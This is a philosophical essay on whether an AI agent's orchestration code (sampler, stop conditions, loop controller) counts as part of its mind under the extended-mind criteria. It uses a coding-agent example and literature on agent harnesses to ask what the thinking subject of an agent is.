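# Is an AI agent's orchestration code part of its mind? The extended-mind criteria applied to sampling, stopping and control loops

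## The network, the sampler, the stop rules and the loop of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little human help. It reads files, runs commands, searches for information and continues from what it finds. Its core is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on text. Ordinary code feeds the network text, turns its output into words, ends the text at some point and starts the network again. When an agent solves a problem, is this code part of what thinks, or only machinery that the thinking uses?

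"Thinking" means cognition in the functional sense, the processing by which a system remembers, reasons and solves problems, whether or not conscious experience goes with it. Engineers also ask which part of an agent does the thinking. In a textbook chapter on programs that send a network's answer back to it for criticism, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call it "a matter for debate" whether the network or the surrounding code does the reflecting. They also compare an agent's stored files to a notebook, which brings in extended-mind theory, the philosophical view that a notebook can under certain conditions be part of its owner's memory. But a notebook holds information, while the code that runs a network mostly selects, halts and repeats, so it is less obvious what the notebook argument implies for that code.

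### One cycle of the agent

A network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. Given a text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely continuations. The network outputs only these scores. The sampling code, or sampler, then picks one token, either the one with the highest score or one from a weighted random draw. Code appends that token to the text, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

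This procedure doesn't end on its own, so after each token the code checks a stop condition, which is any rule that ends a stretch of text or the agent's whole run. A stretch of text commonly ends when the sampler picks a special token that marks the end of a reply, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

The finished reply then goes to the loop controller, the code that calls the network repeatedly, carries out its requests and feeds back the results. A network cannot open a file or start a program. It can only yield text in an agreed format that names a tool (a program the controller is able to run) and supplies the details, such as a file name. The controller looks for a request of this kind in the reply, runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the text and calls the network on the longer text. If the reply holds no request, the controller passes it to the user as the final answer.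 This is the circuit that OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it. In pseudocode:

```
 1  text = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
 2  repeat at most MAX_TURNS times:
 3      reply = empty
 4      repeat:
 5          scores = network(text + reply)
 6          token  = pick_one(scores)
 7          reply  = reply + token
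 8      until token is the end marker, or reply is too long
 9      text = text + reply
10      if reply contains no tool request: return reply
11      text = text + run_tool(reply)
12  return "turn limit reached"
```

Only line 5 is the network. Line 6 is the sampler. The stop conditions are the tests in lines 8 and 10 and the cap in line 2. The remaining lines are the loop controller, which has a small loop inside a large one. The small loop builds a reply token by token, and the large loop joins replies and tool results in sequence. The long reasoning that current networks generate before a tool call also comes from the small loop.

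Real agents can be nearly this short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal coding agent built for teaching and research, whose main loop is 18 lines long. One call in that loop replaces lines 3 to 8 above, because the company that supplies the network runs the inner loop on its own servers. Bolin notes that the developer's program usually works this way, sending text to the provider and getting text back. So the sampler typically runs in a data centre beside the network, while the loop controller may run on the user's laptop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, includes another small agent, mini-SWE-agent. Its loop is deliberately bare, which lets researchers see how far the network's ability can substitute for elaborate code around it.

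The network's output has a good deal of influence over what happens next in the pseudocode, but less in some agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents, classifies them by what drives the loop. In SWE-agent, OpenHands and Codex, the network's output selects the tools, as in the pseudocode. Agentless's code runs stages in a fixed order and calls the network at set points. In Aider, the user chooses the files, and the network has no tools to request.

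### A running example

Suppose an online shop lists its products ten to a page, and a slip in the code makes page one begin with the eleventh product. An automated test catches the slip and fails. The user asks a coding agent to fix the failing test for `products.py`, and the run goes like this:

1. The controller joins the standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request into one text, and calls the network.
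2. Token by token, the network and the sampler produce a request to read `products.py`. The controller reads the file and adds its contents to the text.
3. The network and the sampler produce a request to edit one line, so that a page starts at `(page - 1) * 10` instead of `page * 10`. The controller writes the change to disk and adds a confirmation to the text.
4. They produce a request to run the tests. The controller runs them and adds the result: every test passes.
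5. They produce a short message, with no tool request in it, to the effect that the page calculation was off by one and now works.
6. The controller finds no request in the message, ends the run and shows the message to the user.

Steps 2 to 5 each take one pass through the large loop, so the run has four turns. The small loop repeats far more often. If the edit request in step 3 is sixty tokens long, the network runs sixty times to produce it, and the sampler makes sixty selections.

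The example follows a run that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes in the documentation for its agent software. In that run, too, the agent repairs failing tests in four turns, and Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped it before the edit. In the shop example, a cap of three turns would end the loop after the tests pass in step 4 but before step 5, so the user would have a repaired program and an error message about a turn limit.

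Step 6 also depends on a design choice. In the pseudocode, line 10 ends the job when a reply contains no tool request. In Ark, the network's output must instead name a special action, `finish`, and attach the proposed change. The code that handles this action can still return nothing, in which case the loop continues. If a reply does not fit the agreed format, Ark's controller sends the network one request for a corrected version, and a second failure ends the run.

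### The harness

Engineers call everything around the network the harness. The formula now in circulation, "Agent = Model + Harness", comes from *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), where "model" means the network. Trivedy defines the harness as every piece of code, configuration and execution logic that isn't the model. Besides the pseudocode's control flow, it therefore includes the program that reads files in step 2, the test runner, the standing instructions and any files in which an agent keeps notes between runs. The opening question is about orchestration code, a narrower term that covers the sampler, the stop conditions and the loop controller.

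Definitions of the harness disagree at the edges, and the sampler is the awkward case. Trivedy's list of examples leaves it out, although the definition by subtraction sweeps it in. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) takes over the formula and does put the sampling strategy on the list, together with the limit on reply length. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions that a harness must meet:

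- a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface through which the network can use tools;
- active management of what enters and leaves the text that the network receives;
- at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the network's output complies with instructions.

This definition doesn't treat the sampler as a separate part. That is probably because most people who build agents rent the network through an interface and change at most a setting or two of the sampler, so it looks to them like part of what they rent.

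The formula lists an agent's parts but doesn't specify which of them do the thinking, and those who use it answer that question differently. Trivedy writes that the model "contains the intelligence" and the harness makes that intelligence useful. According to *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, attributes an agent's performance to the interaction among the network, its memory, its tools and its control loop, and concludes that a model's reported test score is really a "model-plus-harness score".

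A result from Trivedy's team supports Gu's point about scores. By changing only the harness, the team moved a coding agent from the top thirty to the top five of Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This shows that the harness affects success, but not that it thinks, since better lighting can also raise a surgeon's success rate. The size of the harness is also weak evidence that it thinks. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that classed about 1.6% of the codebase as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as operational harness. But those percentages cover only the code, and the codebase doesn't include the trained network.

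### A thinker that halts, and code by other hands

One feature that makes the agent an unusual case for a theory about minds and their tools is how little the network does by itself. Running line 5 once on the text from step 1 produces a single list of scores, and then the computation ends. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the network as a memory-less function. A call leaves its settings unchanged, so the next input has to contain everything the next call needs. In the shop example, the call that begins step 4 can use the request, the file and the confirmed edit only because the controller has put all of them into the text again.

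In Codex, each request to the network contains the conversation so far, including the network's earlier reasoning (in encrypted form), its tool requests and their results. Bolin concedes that the total volume of data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers save computation by reusing earlier work when the beginning of the text has not changed, but the network's input is still the whole text. A controller can also send less. Ark includes only the four most recent iterations, plus a short summary of which files the agent has read and which searches it has made. In the six steps above, nothing would drop out. In a run of thirty steps, this limit in the controller's code would remove the contents of a file read at step 2 by step 10, unless the agent read the file again.

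A person who puts the notebook away can still think, though perhaps less well. An agent without its orchestration code produces only one list of scores for one position in a text, so it is hard to say what part of the agent corresponds to the notebook's owner.

The second feature is authorship. People usually write their own notebooks, but an agent's sampler and loop usually come from developers, who finished them before the task existed. Trivedy observes that a network does not, out of the box, set up the environment it runs in. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the abilities inside the network from the infrastructure that the system provides, and both from code that the agent writes and runs during a task. In step 3, the agent wrote the corrected line itself but relied on someone else's loop to save it to disk.

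The network and the harness are not fully separate, because the harness can shape the network before any task begins. According to Trivedy, products such as Claude Code and Codex use networks trained partly inside a harness, and changing the logic of a familiar editing tool can then make the network perform worse. Agents can also write orchestration code. Codex wrote almost all of Ark's 1,471 lines, which Valente reviewed, though it was writing them for a different agent. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a Claude Code feature that lets the network write its own script during a task, and the script can start up to 1,000 helper agents, 16 at a time.

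## What the extended-mind criteria require

To decide whether a sampler or a loop controller is part of an agent's thinking, we need a test for when something outside a thinker belongs to its thinking. Philosophers usually apply the tests that Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed in *The extended mind*. The paper makes two arguments, which yield different criteria. One is about processes, such as working out whether a shape fits a gap, and the other is about beliefs that a person holds without currently thinking of them. The difference matters here because orchestration code is a process that stores almost nothing.

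### Rotating a shape in the head or on the screen

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people at computer screens, each judging whether a geometric shape would fit a socket. The first rotates the shape mentally. The second can do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen. The third, who lives in the future, has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

Players of the video game Tetris, who must steer falling shapes into slots, can rotate a shape in their heads or by pressing a button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while the same turn in the head takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to position a shape whose slot they have already chosen.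 They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make recognition or search easier.

Clark and Chalmers compare three ways of rotating a shape: in the head, with a neural implant, and by pressing a button that rotates it on a screen. Rotation by implant seems to be as much a part of the person's thinking as ordinary mental rotation. The button performs the same computation as the implant, except that person and machine share the work. The only remaining difference is location, and an opponent who appeals to the skull assumes what is in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude with what is now known as the parity principle: a process that would count as cognitive if it were done in the head counts as cognitive wherever it is done.

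A reader who doubts that the implant does any thinking can reject the argument at that step. Clark adds a case for such readers in the later essay *Memento's Revenge*. He imagines Martians who are born with the fast rotator. Clark expects no one to hesitate to call their use of it mental rotation, and the implant differs from the Martian organ only in its origin.

### What parity compares

The principle does not require an outside process to work the way the brain does. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, shows that such a requirement would rule out nearly everything outside the skull. For example, people recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. A list in a notebook has no such pattern, so the notebook would fail if human memory were the standard.

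Wheeler's correction keeps the outside process exactly as it is and changes only its location. We imagine that something in the head performs the same function and ask whether it would count as part of a cognitive process. If it would, then the process already counted when it was outside, because its contribution is the same. The test doesn't require knowing how human brains actually do the job.

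In the 2008 book *Supersizing the Mind*, Clark describes the parity principle as a "veil of metabolic ignorance", under which we judge a process by what it does without knowing whether living tissue does it. Clark adds that parity concerns equality of opportunity, so an outside process need not perform just like the human inner one. *Memento's Revenge* describes the principle as only "a rule of thumb", so it helps identify candidates for inclusion but does not define cognition.

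Judging the relocated process still requires a standard, and Clark and Wheeler propose different ones. Clark relies on a rough everyday sense of what counts as cognition rather than, say, digestion. Wheeler thinks this everyday sense already places thinking inside the skin, so he wants a scientific account of cognition that leaves its location open. Philosophers call such an account a mark of the cognitive.

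The choice of standard makes little difference for a notebook, since most people have a firm idea of what remembering is. But few people have a ready intuition about whether a weighted random draw among a hundred thousand scored words would be thinking if a brain did it, so the verdict on a sampler may depend on the standard.

### Coupled systems

Clark and Chalmers also require the person and the external object to interact in both directions, forming what they call a coupled system. They hold that in such a system every component plays an active causal role, the components jointly govern behaviour in the way that cognition usually does, and removing the external component lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would.

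Clark and Chalmers give the example of a Scrabble player who shuffles the letter tiles on the rack to find a word. The player's ideas change the arrangement, the new arrangement prompts further ideas, and the resulting word comes from both. One could describe this as a series of inputs to the brain and actions by the hand, but they argue that nobody would describe the process so laboriously if it all happened in the head.

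The loss of competence is weak evidence by itself, because cutting an agent's electricity also lowers its competence, and nobody considers the power supply part of its mind. The two-way influence is stronger evidence. A power supply keeps the network running but doesn't respond to the network's output, whereas the arrangement of the tiles changes with each of the player's ideas.

Clark and Chalmers stress that the influence must be active during the task. They contrast their view with Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge's older thesis that the meaning of a person's thoughts depends partly on the surroundings in which that person learned the words. Those surroundings may be far away and long past. The Scrabble tiles, by contrast, matter because of their effect on the player during the game.

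Clark and Chalmers require the coupling between a person and an external resource to be reliable, because they partly accept the objection that real cognitive abilities are portable ones, which a person can bring to any task. The coupling doesn't have to be permanent. If people could one day plug an extra short-term memory module into the brain, the processes that used it would be cognitive for as long as it stayed plugged in.

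### Otto's notebook

The argument about belief starts with two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga had a standing belief that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his behaviour just as her stored memory guides hers.

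The most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that Inga could be described the same way: she believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the museum. Nobody describes Inga like this because she simply uses her memory, and after long habit Otto uses his notebook in the same way.

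Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts the comparison between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory but draws the opposite conclusion. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by affecting what he is thinking at the time, so his current thoughts are enough to explain the walk. The same is true of Inga's stored memory. Gertler therefore counts only current states as mental in the strict sense, which excludes both Otto's notebook and Inga's standing beliefs. The position is consistent, but it removes most of what a person knows from that person's mind. Anyone who rejects that result but still wants to exclude the notebook has to find a relevant difference between the notebook and the memory.

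The critic Keith Butler objects that the brain always has the final say over what Otto does. Clark replies by applying the same rule inside the head. If only the part that makes the final choice belonged to the mind, the mind might shrink to the frontal lobes, and long-term memory, which never decides anything, would fall outside it. So on Clark's view, a resource can belong to a mind without making the final choice.

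To say how far the argument reaches, Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constancy.** The notebook is always with Otto, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. This is the availability condition, and it has two halves, since the resource must be there and the person must typically use it.
- **Easy access.** Otto gets at the information without difficulty.
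- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds without examining it. This is the endorsement condition.
- **Past endorsement.** The entry is there because Otto once consciously accepted it. This is the past-endorsement condition.

None of these criteria has to be met perfectly. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga also loses access to some of her memories when she is asleep or drunk, and she keeps her beliefs. A slow connection doesn't rule out belief either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and they think she clearly believes what she can still recall. A guidebook that Otto consulted once would be a much worse candidate for part of his mind than the notebook.

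Clark and Chalmers leave open whether past endorsement is required, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without consciously accepting the content. In a footnote, they add that both constancy and past endorsement bring in a person's history, and that one might drop the historical element or keep it in a minor role. Clark's later list in *Memento's Revenge* has three conditions and omits past endorsement.

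A resource can also stop meeting the endorsement condition. Kim Sterelny had argued that outside records differ from inner ones because other people can sabotage them. Clark replied that if someone began to tamper with the notebook, and Otto noticed and grew cautious, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind. On Clark's view, the less a person guards against error or deceit in a source, the more that source resembles an inner one.

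### Sample verdicts

Clark applies the three later conditions to several examples. The rotation implant and Otto's notebook meet them. A book in Clark's home library does not. Access to Google from a mobile phone also fails, because people don't automatically accept what they find there. Other people typically fail too, though in rare cases one could meet the conditions.

Some of these verdicts depend on the user as much as on the resource. Clark and Chalmers had already written that the Internet would probably fail "on multiple counts", unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. The same search engine could be part of one person's mind but not another's.

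The criteria may not give a definite answer in every case. If a person usually checks a pocket organiser before acting but sometimes just says "I don't know", its contents count less clearly as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers allow that the question may be indeterminate in such cases, or that the answer may vary with the standards of the conversation, but they deny that this casts doubt on the central cases. So if the criteria gave no definite answer for some piece of orchestration code, that would not by itself show that they had failed.

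### From stored information to running code

Clark and Chalmers offered parity and two-way coupling as criteria for processes. They drew the conditions of constancy, access and endorsement from the case of Otto's notebook, which stores information. An agent's orchestration code is a process and stores very little information. The sampler has a few settings, and the loop controller keeps a count of turns and passes along text produced elsewhere. Parity and two-way coupling therefore apply to the code directly, but the conditions from Otto's case need rewording.

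There is a precedent for applying the criteria to processes. Clark's three later conditions apply to any non-biological candidate for inclusion in a person's cognitive system, and the implant that meets them carries out a process, rotating shapes. But the easy-access and endorsement conditions still refer to information, and only the availability condition is about the resource itself.

The table gives one wording of each criterion for orchestration code. The "core subject" is the thinker that an outside resource joins, such as Otto in the case of his notebook. The wording does not specify what the core subject of an AI agent is.

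| Criterion | Original application | Wording for orchestration code |
|---|---|---|
| Parity principle | Processes | If a person's brain performed the code's function, that function would count as part of a cognitive process. |
| Two-way coupling | Processes | The code and the core subject continually affect each other during the task, they jointly govern what the agent does, and the agent does worse without the code. |
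| Availability condition | Stored information | The code runs reliably when the task calls for it, and the core subject's work typically goes through it. |
| Easy access | Stored information | The code takes effect without special effort or a delay that interrupts the work. |
| Endorsement condition | Stored information | The core subject goes on from the code's result more or less automatically, without checking it. |
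| Past-endorsement condition (disputed) | Stored information | The code is in place because the core subject once considered it and accepted it. |

The parity test is worded in terms of a person's brain because an agent has no head. One could instead imagine the neural network performing the code's function, but then the answer would depend on whether the network itself thinks, which many people doubt. Imagining a person's brain is better because intuitions about what counts as thinking are firmest for people.

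Of the criteria, endorsement changes the most when applied to orchestration code. Otto endorses a notebook entry by believing it, but nobody can believe or disbelieve a selected token or a halt, because neither is a statement. The nearest equivalent is continuing from the result without checking it, which is also close to Clark's measure of how far a person guards against a source. The past-endorsement criterion here omits "consciously" because the question about agents concerns cognition in the functional sense.

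A thought experiment by Gertler exposes a weakness in the endorsement condition that matters more for code than for notebooks. An evil demon controls the thoughts of a woman, Elsa, by putting beliefs directly into her mind. The demon never sleeps, so it is constantly available. Elsa needn't decode anything, so access is easy. She cannot resist the beliefs, so she accepts them automatically. Gertler thinks the past endorsement condition would also be met if Elsa had willingly given the demon control, mistakenly believing it was good. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, the demon seems to be the sort of thing she has in mind. Gertler takes this as a reason to reject the argument from Otto, though she expects that Clark and Chalmers would accept the demon as part of Elsa's mind.

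Otto and Elsa both accept what they receive without checking it, but only Otto could check. The endorsement condition, as Clark and Chalmers wrote it, covers both cases. Clark's remark about a suspicious Otto suggests that trust counts for more when it could turn into distrust. Where a core subject has no way to check a result, it is fair to say that the code meets the condition only by default, and to give that less weight.

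The Tetris button meets some of the reworded criteria but not all of them. While the game lasts, it satisfies parity and two-way coupling, access is easy, and the player acts on the rotated image without checking it. But Clark points out that the player has the button only at the console, whereas the person with the implant carries the rotator everywhere, so the button fails the availability condition. Clark and Chalmers still count it as part of the player's thinking. *Memento's Revenge* explains how, since its version of the parity principle makes the outside part cognitive only "for that time". Parity and coupling thus bear on whether something is part of an episode of thinking, and availability bears on whether it belongs to the thinker's standing equipment, so a piece of code could be one without being the other.

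A component also doesn't have to think by itself to meet the criteria. Clark concedes that the notebook alone is not a cognitive system, and adds that a single neuron isn't one either. A loop controller would therefore not fail the criteria just because its eighteen lines of code cannot reason.

### An agent's files

The criteria apply most easily to an AI agent's use of external files, where the network corresponds to Otto and the files to his notebook. Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) instead discusses people who incorporate AI into their thinking.

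In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) gives this comparison a mathematical form. A network can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which Mainen treats as one page. An agent looking for one item in *N* unordered pages of notes reads (*N* + 1)/2 pages on average to find it. If the notes have an index in which each page points to *b* others, the agent needs at most ⌈log*_b_* *N*⌉ + 1 reads. For 10,000 pages and 100 pointers per page, that is 3 reads instead of about 5,000.

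Mainen tested the prediction with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. The agent had to find the value for a given key, with ten entries on each page. With 500 random entries, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and 1 page with one. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which is good evidence that the agent relied on the index. Clark and Chalmers describe a similar case, Twin Otto, who is just like Otto inside the skin but wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks to the wrong place.

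Mainen concludes that a network with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a network with a tool. In Mainen's view, the parity principle holds because the files do what a larger page would do. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only counts page reads, and the count would be the same if the files were just a very good tool. It does show how much competence the agent loses without the index, which is one part of the coupling criterion.

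Mainen adds that the agent must actually consult the store. The evidence comes from a version of the test that used a two-level index and encyclopedia facts, which the network had very probably met in training. With 200 entries, accuracy was 27%. In 22 of 30 trials the agent used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens, and the median number of pages it read was zero, because the network kept generating plausible answers. When plain integers replaced the facts, accuracy with the same kind of index was perfect. Mainen calls a network that ignores its index a closed system, not an extended one. In the terms of Otto's case, the files were easy to reach but the agent didn't typically use them, so half of the availability condition failed. Mainen cautions that other networks may behave differently. The stronger GPT-5.4 made no errors on the random entries, though that test gives a network no familiar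 facts to fall back on.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turn the same conditions into engineering requirements. They read constancy and easy access as a limit on delay. If memory may take up a share *β* of an agent's time, each reasoning step lasts *r* seconds and each lookup takes *c* seconds, then the agent can afford

*f* = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × (*r* / *c*)

lookups per step. With a tenth of the time for memory and steps of one second, a store inside the agent's own program, with a small local program to encode the queries, allows about 953 lookups per step. If a remote service encodes the queries, the figure is 0.55, so the agent cannot look something up at every step. The delay affects what agents do as well as how long they take. When Khan and Lipizzi held the time allowance fixed and slowed the store to 110 milliseconds per lookup, the number of needless repeated actions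 rose from 0 to 7.2 out of 12.

In another experiment, the agents saved up to 17 items in a store but read from it exactly once per run, even though the store was fast. When the code did not filter out duplicate entries, every fact an agent missed was in the store, but that one reading had not retrieved it. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that consultation and endorsement depend on the loop, not the store. They contrast these agents with a loop that has a "loop guard", code that checks the store before every action and acts on the answer. They say such a loop meets the conditions by construction.

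Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, discuss "Digital Andy", a system that connects an OpenAI network to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, a program finds the most similar passages and gives them to the network. Unlike Otto, who consults his notebook himself, the network neither requests nor retrieves the passages. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though in a footnote they attribute this view to the lead author and say that they don't all agree on how much the problem matters. They think that systems in which the network itself decides when to search would avoid this problem.

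So the feature that satisfies the conditions for Khan and Lipizzi counts against extension for Smart. Clark and Chalmers require that Otto rarely act without consulting his notebook. The question of whether someone else could consult it for him doesn't arise, because he always does it himself. In an agent, the network may request a file, as it did with `products.py` in the shop example, or the controller may supply the file unasked. When the controller supplies it, the orchestration code makes the files meet the availability condition, and it can do this whether or not it is part of a mind.

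## Who the thinking subject is in an AI agent

Most of the reworded criteria mention a core subject without specifying what that is in an AI agent. They need one, because a resource has to be available to someone, and someone has to accept what it delivers. In Otto's case the subject is a living person, and his body marks what counts as outside him. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, makes this dependence explicit by condensing the 1998 paper into the thesis that things external to a subject can partly make up that subject's cognitive processes and mental states when they play the right role in driving cognition. To apply this to an agent, we have to know which subject the sampler or the loop controller might be external to.

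Clark and Chalmers also conclude that Otto himself is an extended system, an organism coupled to outside resources. Their argument starts with a small subject and ends with a larger one, so applying it to an AI agent requires something to play the organism's part at the start. If nothing does, the parity principle is the least affected, because it concerns a function. Availability, easy access, endorsement and two-way coupling are all relations between a subject and a resource, so they can't be checked without a starting subject.

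### Four candidates

| Candidate | Inside from the start | Left to test |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | The computation that turns a text into scores | Sampler, stop conditions, loop controller, files, tools |
| The network with its sampler | That computation, the choice of each token, and the small loop that repeats the two | Stop conditions, loop controller, files, tools |
| The conversation thread | Successive runs of the network, joined by a shared history | Loop controller, stop conditions, files, tools; the sampler is a borderline case |
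| The character in the conversation | A pattern of behaviour that network and code produce together | Files and tools; orchestration code fits the test badly |

Engineers often treat the network alone as the thinking subject. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning entirely to the network and gives the harness execution, memory and communication. But it also defines the harness as what turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into an agent capable of multi-step reasoning. These statements are compatible only if reasoning happens within the steps and the harness merely connects them, which is one of the points in dispute.

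"The network" is also ambiguous. It can mean the trained function, an abstract object that stays the same however many conversations it serves. It can also mean a machine that runs the function, but one machine handles many conversations at once, and one conversation may move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, therefore prefer the "virtual instance", the network as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware.

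If the subject includes the sampler, it can produce words. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds it obvious that we talk to a combination of the network's trained settings, the conversation so far and the inference algorithm, the procedure that runs the network to generate text. This boundary is convenient because it roughly matches what a developer rents from a provider. But the sampler's location on the provider's server is no better a reason to include it than being outside the skull was to exclude Otto's notebook.

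In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. In the definition Congdon quotes, a thread is a series of running instances of a network, where each later instance receives the previous one's conversation history as its context. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though it exists on many machines around the world.

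Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, identify the thinking subject as the character, the person-like figure with apparently stable beliefs and habits that a user meets in a conversation. They think the character has a mind that emerges as user and network model each other, rather than one inside the network. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard that a system has mental states if ascribing them is the best way to predict its behaviour efficiently. Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*, doesn't meet this standard because physics predicts a volleyball well enough. Characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons don't meet it because the players' own minds already explain what the characters do. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character does,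 because the network behind it has no coherent psychology of its own that could explain the character's behaviour as a player's mind would.

They present this as a plausibility case that depends on Dennett's standard and on conversation, but a coding agent converses very little. In the shop example the user sends one message, and for the rest of the run the agent exchanges text with a file system and a test program, neither of which forms a model of anyone. Assuming that the agent is trying to make the test pass is still a good way to predict its next step, so part of the case carries over. But the extended-mind criteria fit differently. The character can consult `products.py`, as Otto consults his notebook, but it doesn't consult the network, sampler and loop, which together produce the character much as neurons produce a person's thinking.

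### Too little subject or too much

Suppose the core subject is the bare network. Clark and Chalmers ask whether information is easily available when the subject needs it. Once the network has returned its scores, no computation is under way that could need anything, and by the time the next run starts, the sampler has run and the controller has put the text in place. So there is no moment when the network needs the code and the code is either available or missing. The endorsement criterion doesn't apply either. Otto could doubt a notebook entry and set it aside, but that takes time and a choice of what to do next, and a single run of the network allows neither.

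Two-way coupling is also hard to establish. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because it is neither the product of its own activity nor even directly affected by it. The sampler's choice changes the next input but not the network's parameters. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) consider the simplest conceivable agent, which consists only of repeated calls to a network, with no accumulated text, memory or tools. Each call leaves behind one query and one output, and they find it unclear how to distinguish such an agent from the network, the user's prompts or the environment that the text describes. Both papers are about agency, which requires more than functional cognition, so they do not show that no thinking goes on in the network, but they do show that there is little for a resource to be coupled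 to.

The thinking subject could also be the whole agent, which engineers define as a network plus a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, adds that the two carry out the loop jointly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent as "a model operating inside a harness" rather than a model with extra capabilities attached. If the whole agent is the subject, the sampler and the controller are part of it. The extended-mind thesis concerns external things, so its criteria would not apply to them.

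The definition also does not show that the code thinks. Otto's kidneys are inside him, and he would soon stop thinking without them, but they are not part of his mind. Only the parity criterion is still useful here, because we can ask whether an inner part's function is cognitive. An opponent of the extended mind could ask the same question.

### A naked mind or no thinker at all

Clark and Chalmers faced a related problem in the portability objection, which led them to require reliable coupling. The objection holds that real cognition is whatever remains when we strip a thinker of everything detachable, which they call the Naked Mind. They grant that the brain and body form a portable package of this kind, and that it is of interest in its own right, but they question where its boundary lies. People count on their fingers, and the engineer of popular image wears a slide rule on his belt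 wherever he goes. If people always carried calculators in the same way, it would be hard to say why the calculators fell outside the package.

If reliable coupling is what matters, an agent's loop meets the criterion better than any notebook, because in a working agent the network never runs without it. But this argument assumes that a thinker remains when the coupling is gone, as Otto does without his notebook. A network without its loop can only respond to text that something else supplies, and has no operations it can bring to a task.

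A single run of the network still involves a good deal of processing. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a network given the words "Michael Jordan plays" combines the two names into a representation of the player, retrieves facts about him stored in its weights, and so favours "basketball" as the next word. Functionally, this is close to remembering. They also cite work on Claude in which the network had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the network began the second line, and the line ended with that word. A single run can therefore contain a plan for a line that takes many more runs to write.

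The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting chatbot character is an illusion, but on Keeling and Street's reading, even he allows that individual runs might have momentary mental states. So it may be too harsh to say that the network without its loop is no thinker at all, though "naked mind" seems too generous a name for it. During a run, the network can do something like recalling and planning, but the run is too short for any resource to be reliably available to it.

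### The thread as a way out

A thread lasts long enough for the extended-mind criteria to apply to it. In the shop run, it extends from the user's request to the closing message. In step 4 the agent tests the edit it made in step 3, so we can ask which results a thread relies on without checking and which it examines. We can also ask what is available to it, since a cap of three turns deprives the thread of a fourth turn that it could still have used.

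Treating the thread as the thinking subject also avoids making the orchestration code part of the mind by definition. The thread consists of runs of the network. The code that sends the history from one run to the next connects them but isn't one of them, so whether it is part of the mind is still an open question. This code trivially meets the availability condition, because a thread exists only where something passes the history on. Otto's heartbeat is also constantly available to him, and nobody takes that as evidence that it belongs to his mind. The condition is a more useful test for code that a thread could lack, such as a turn cap or a routine that looks up files unasked.

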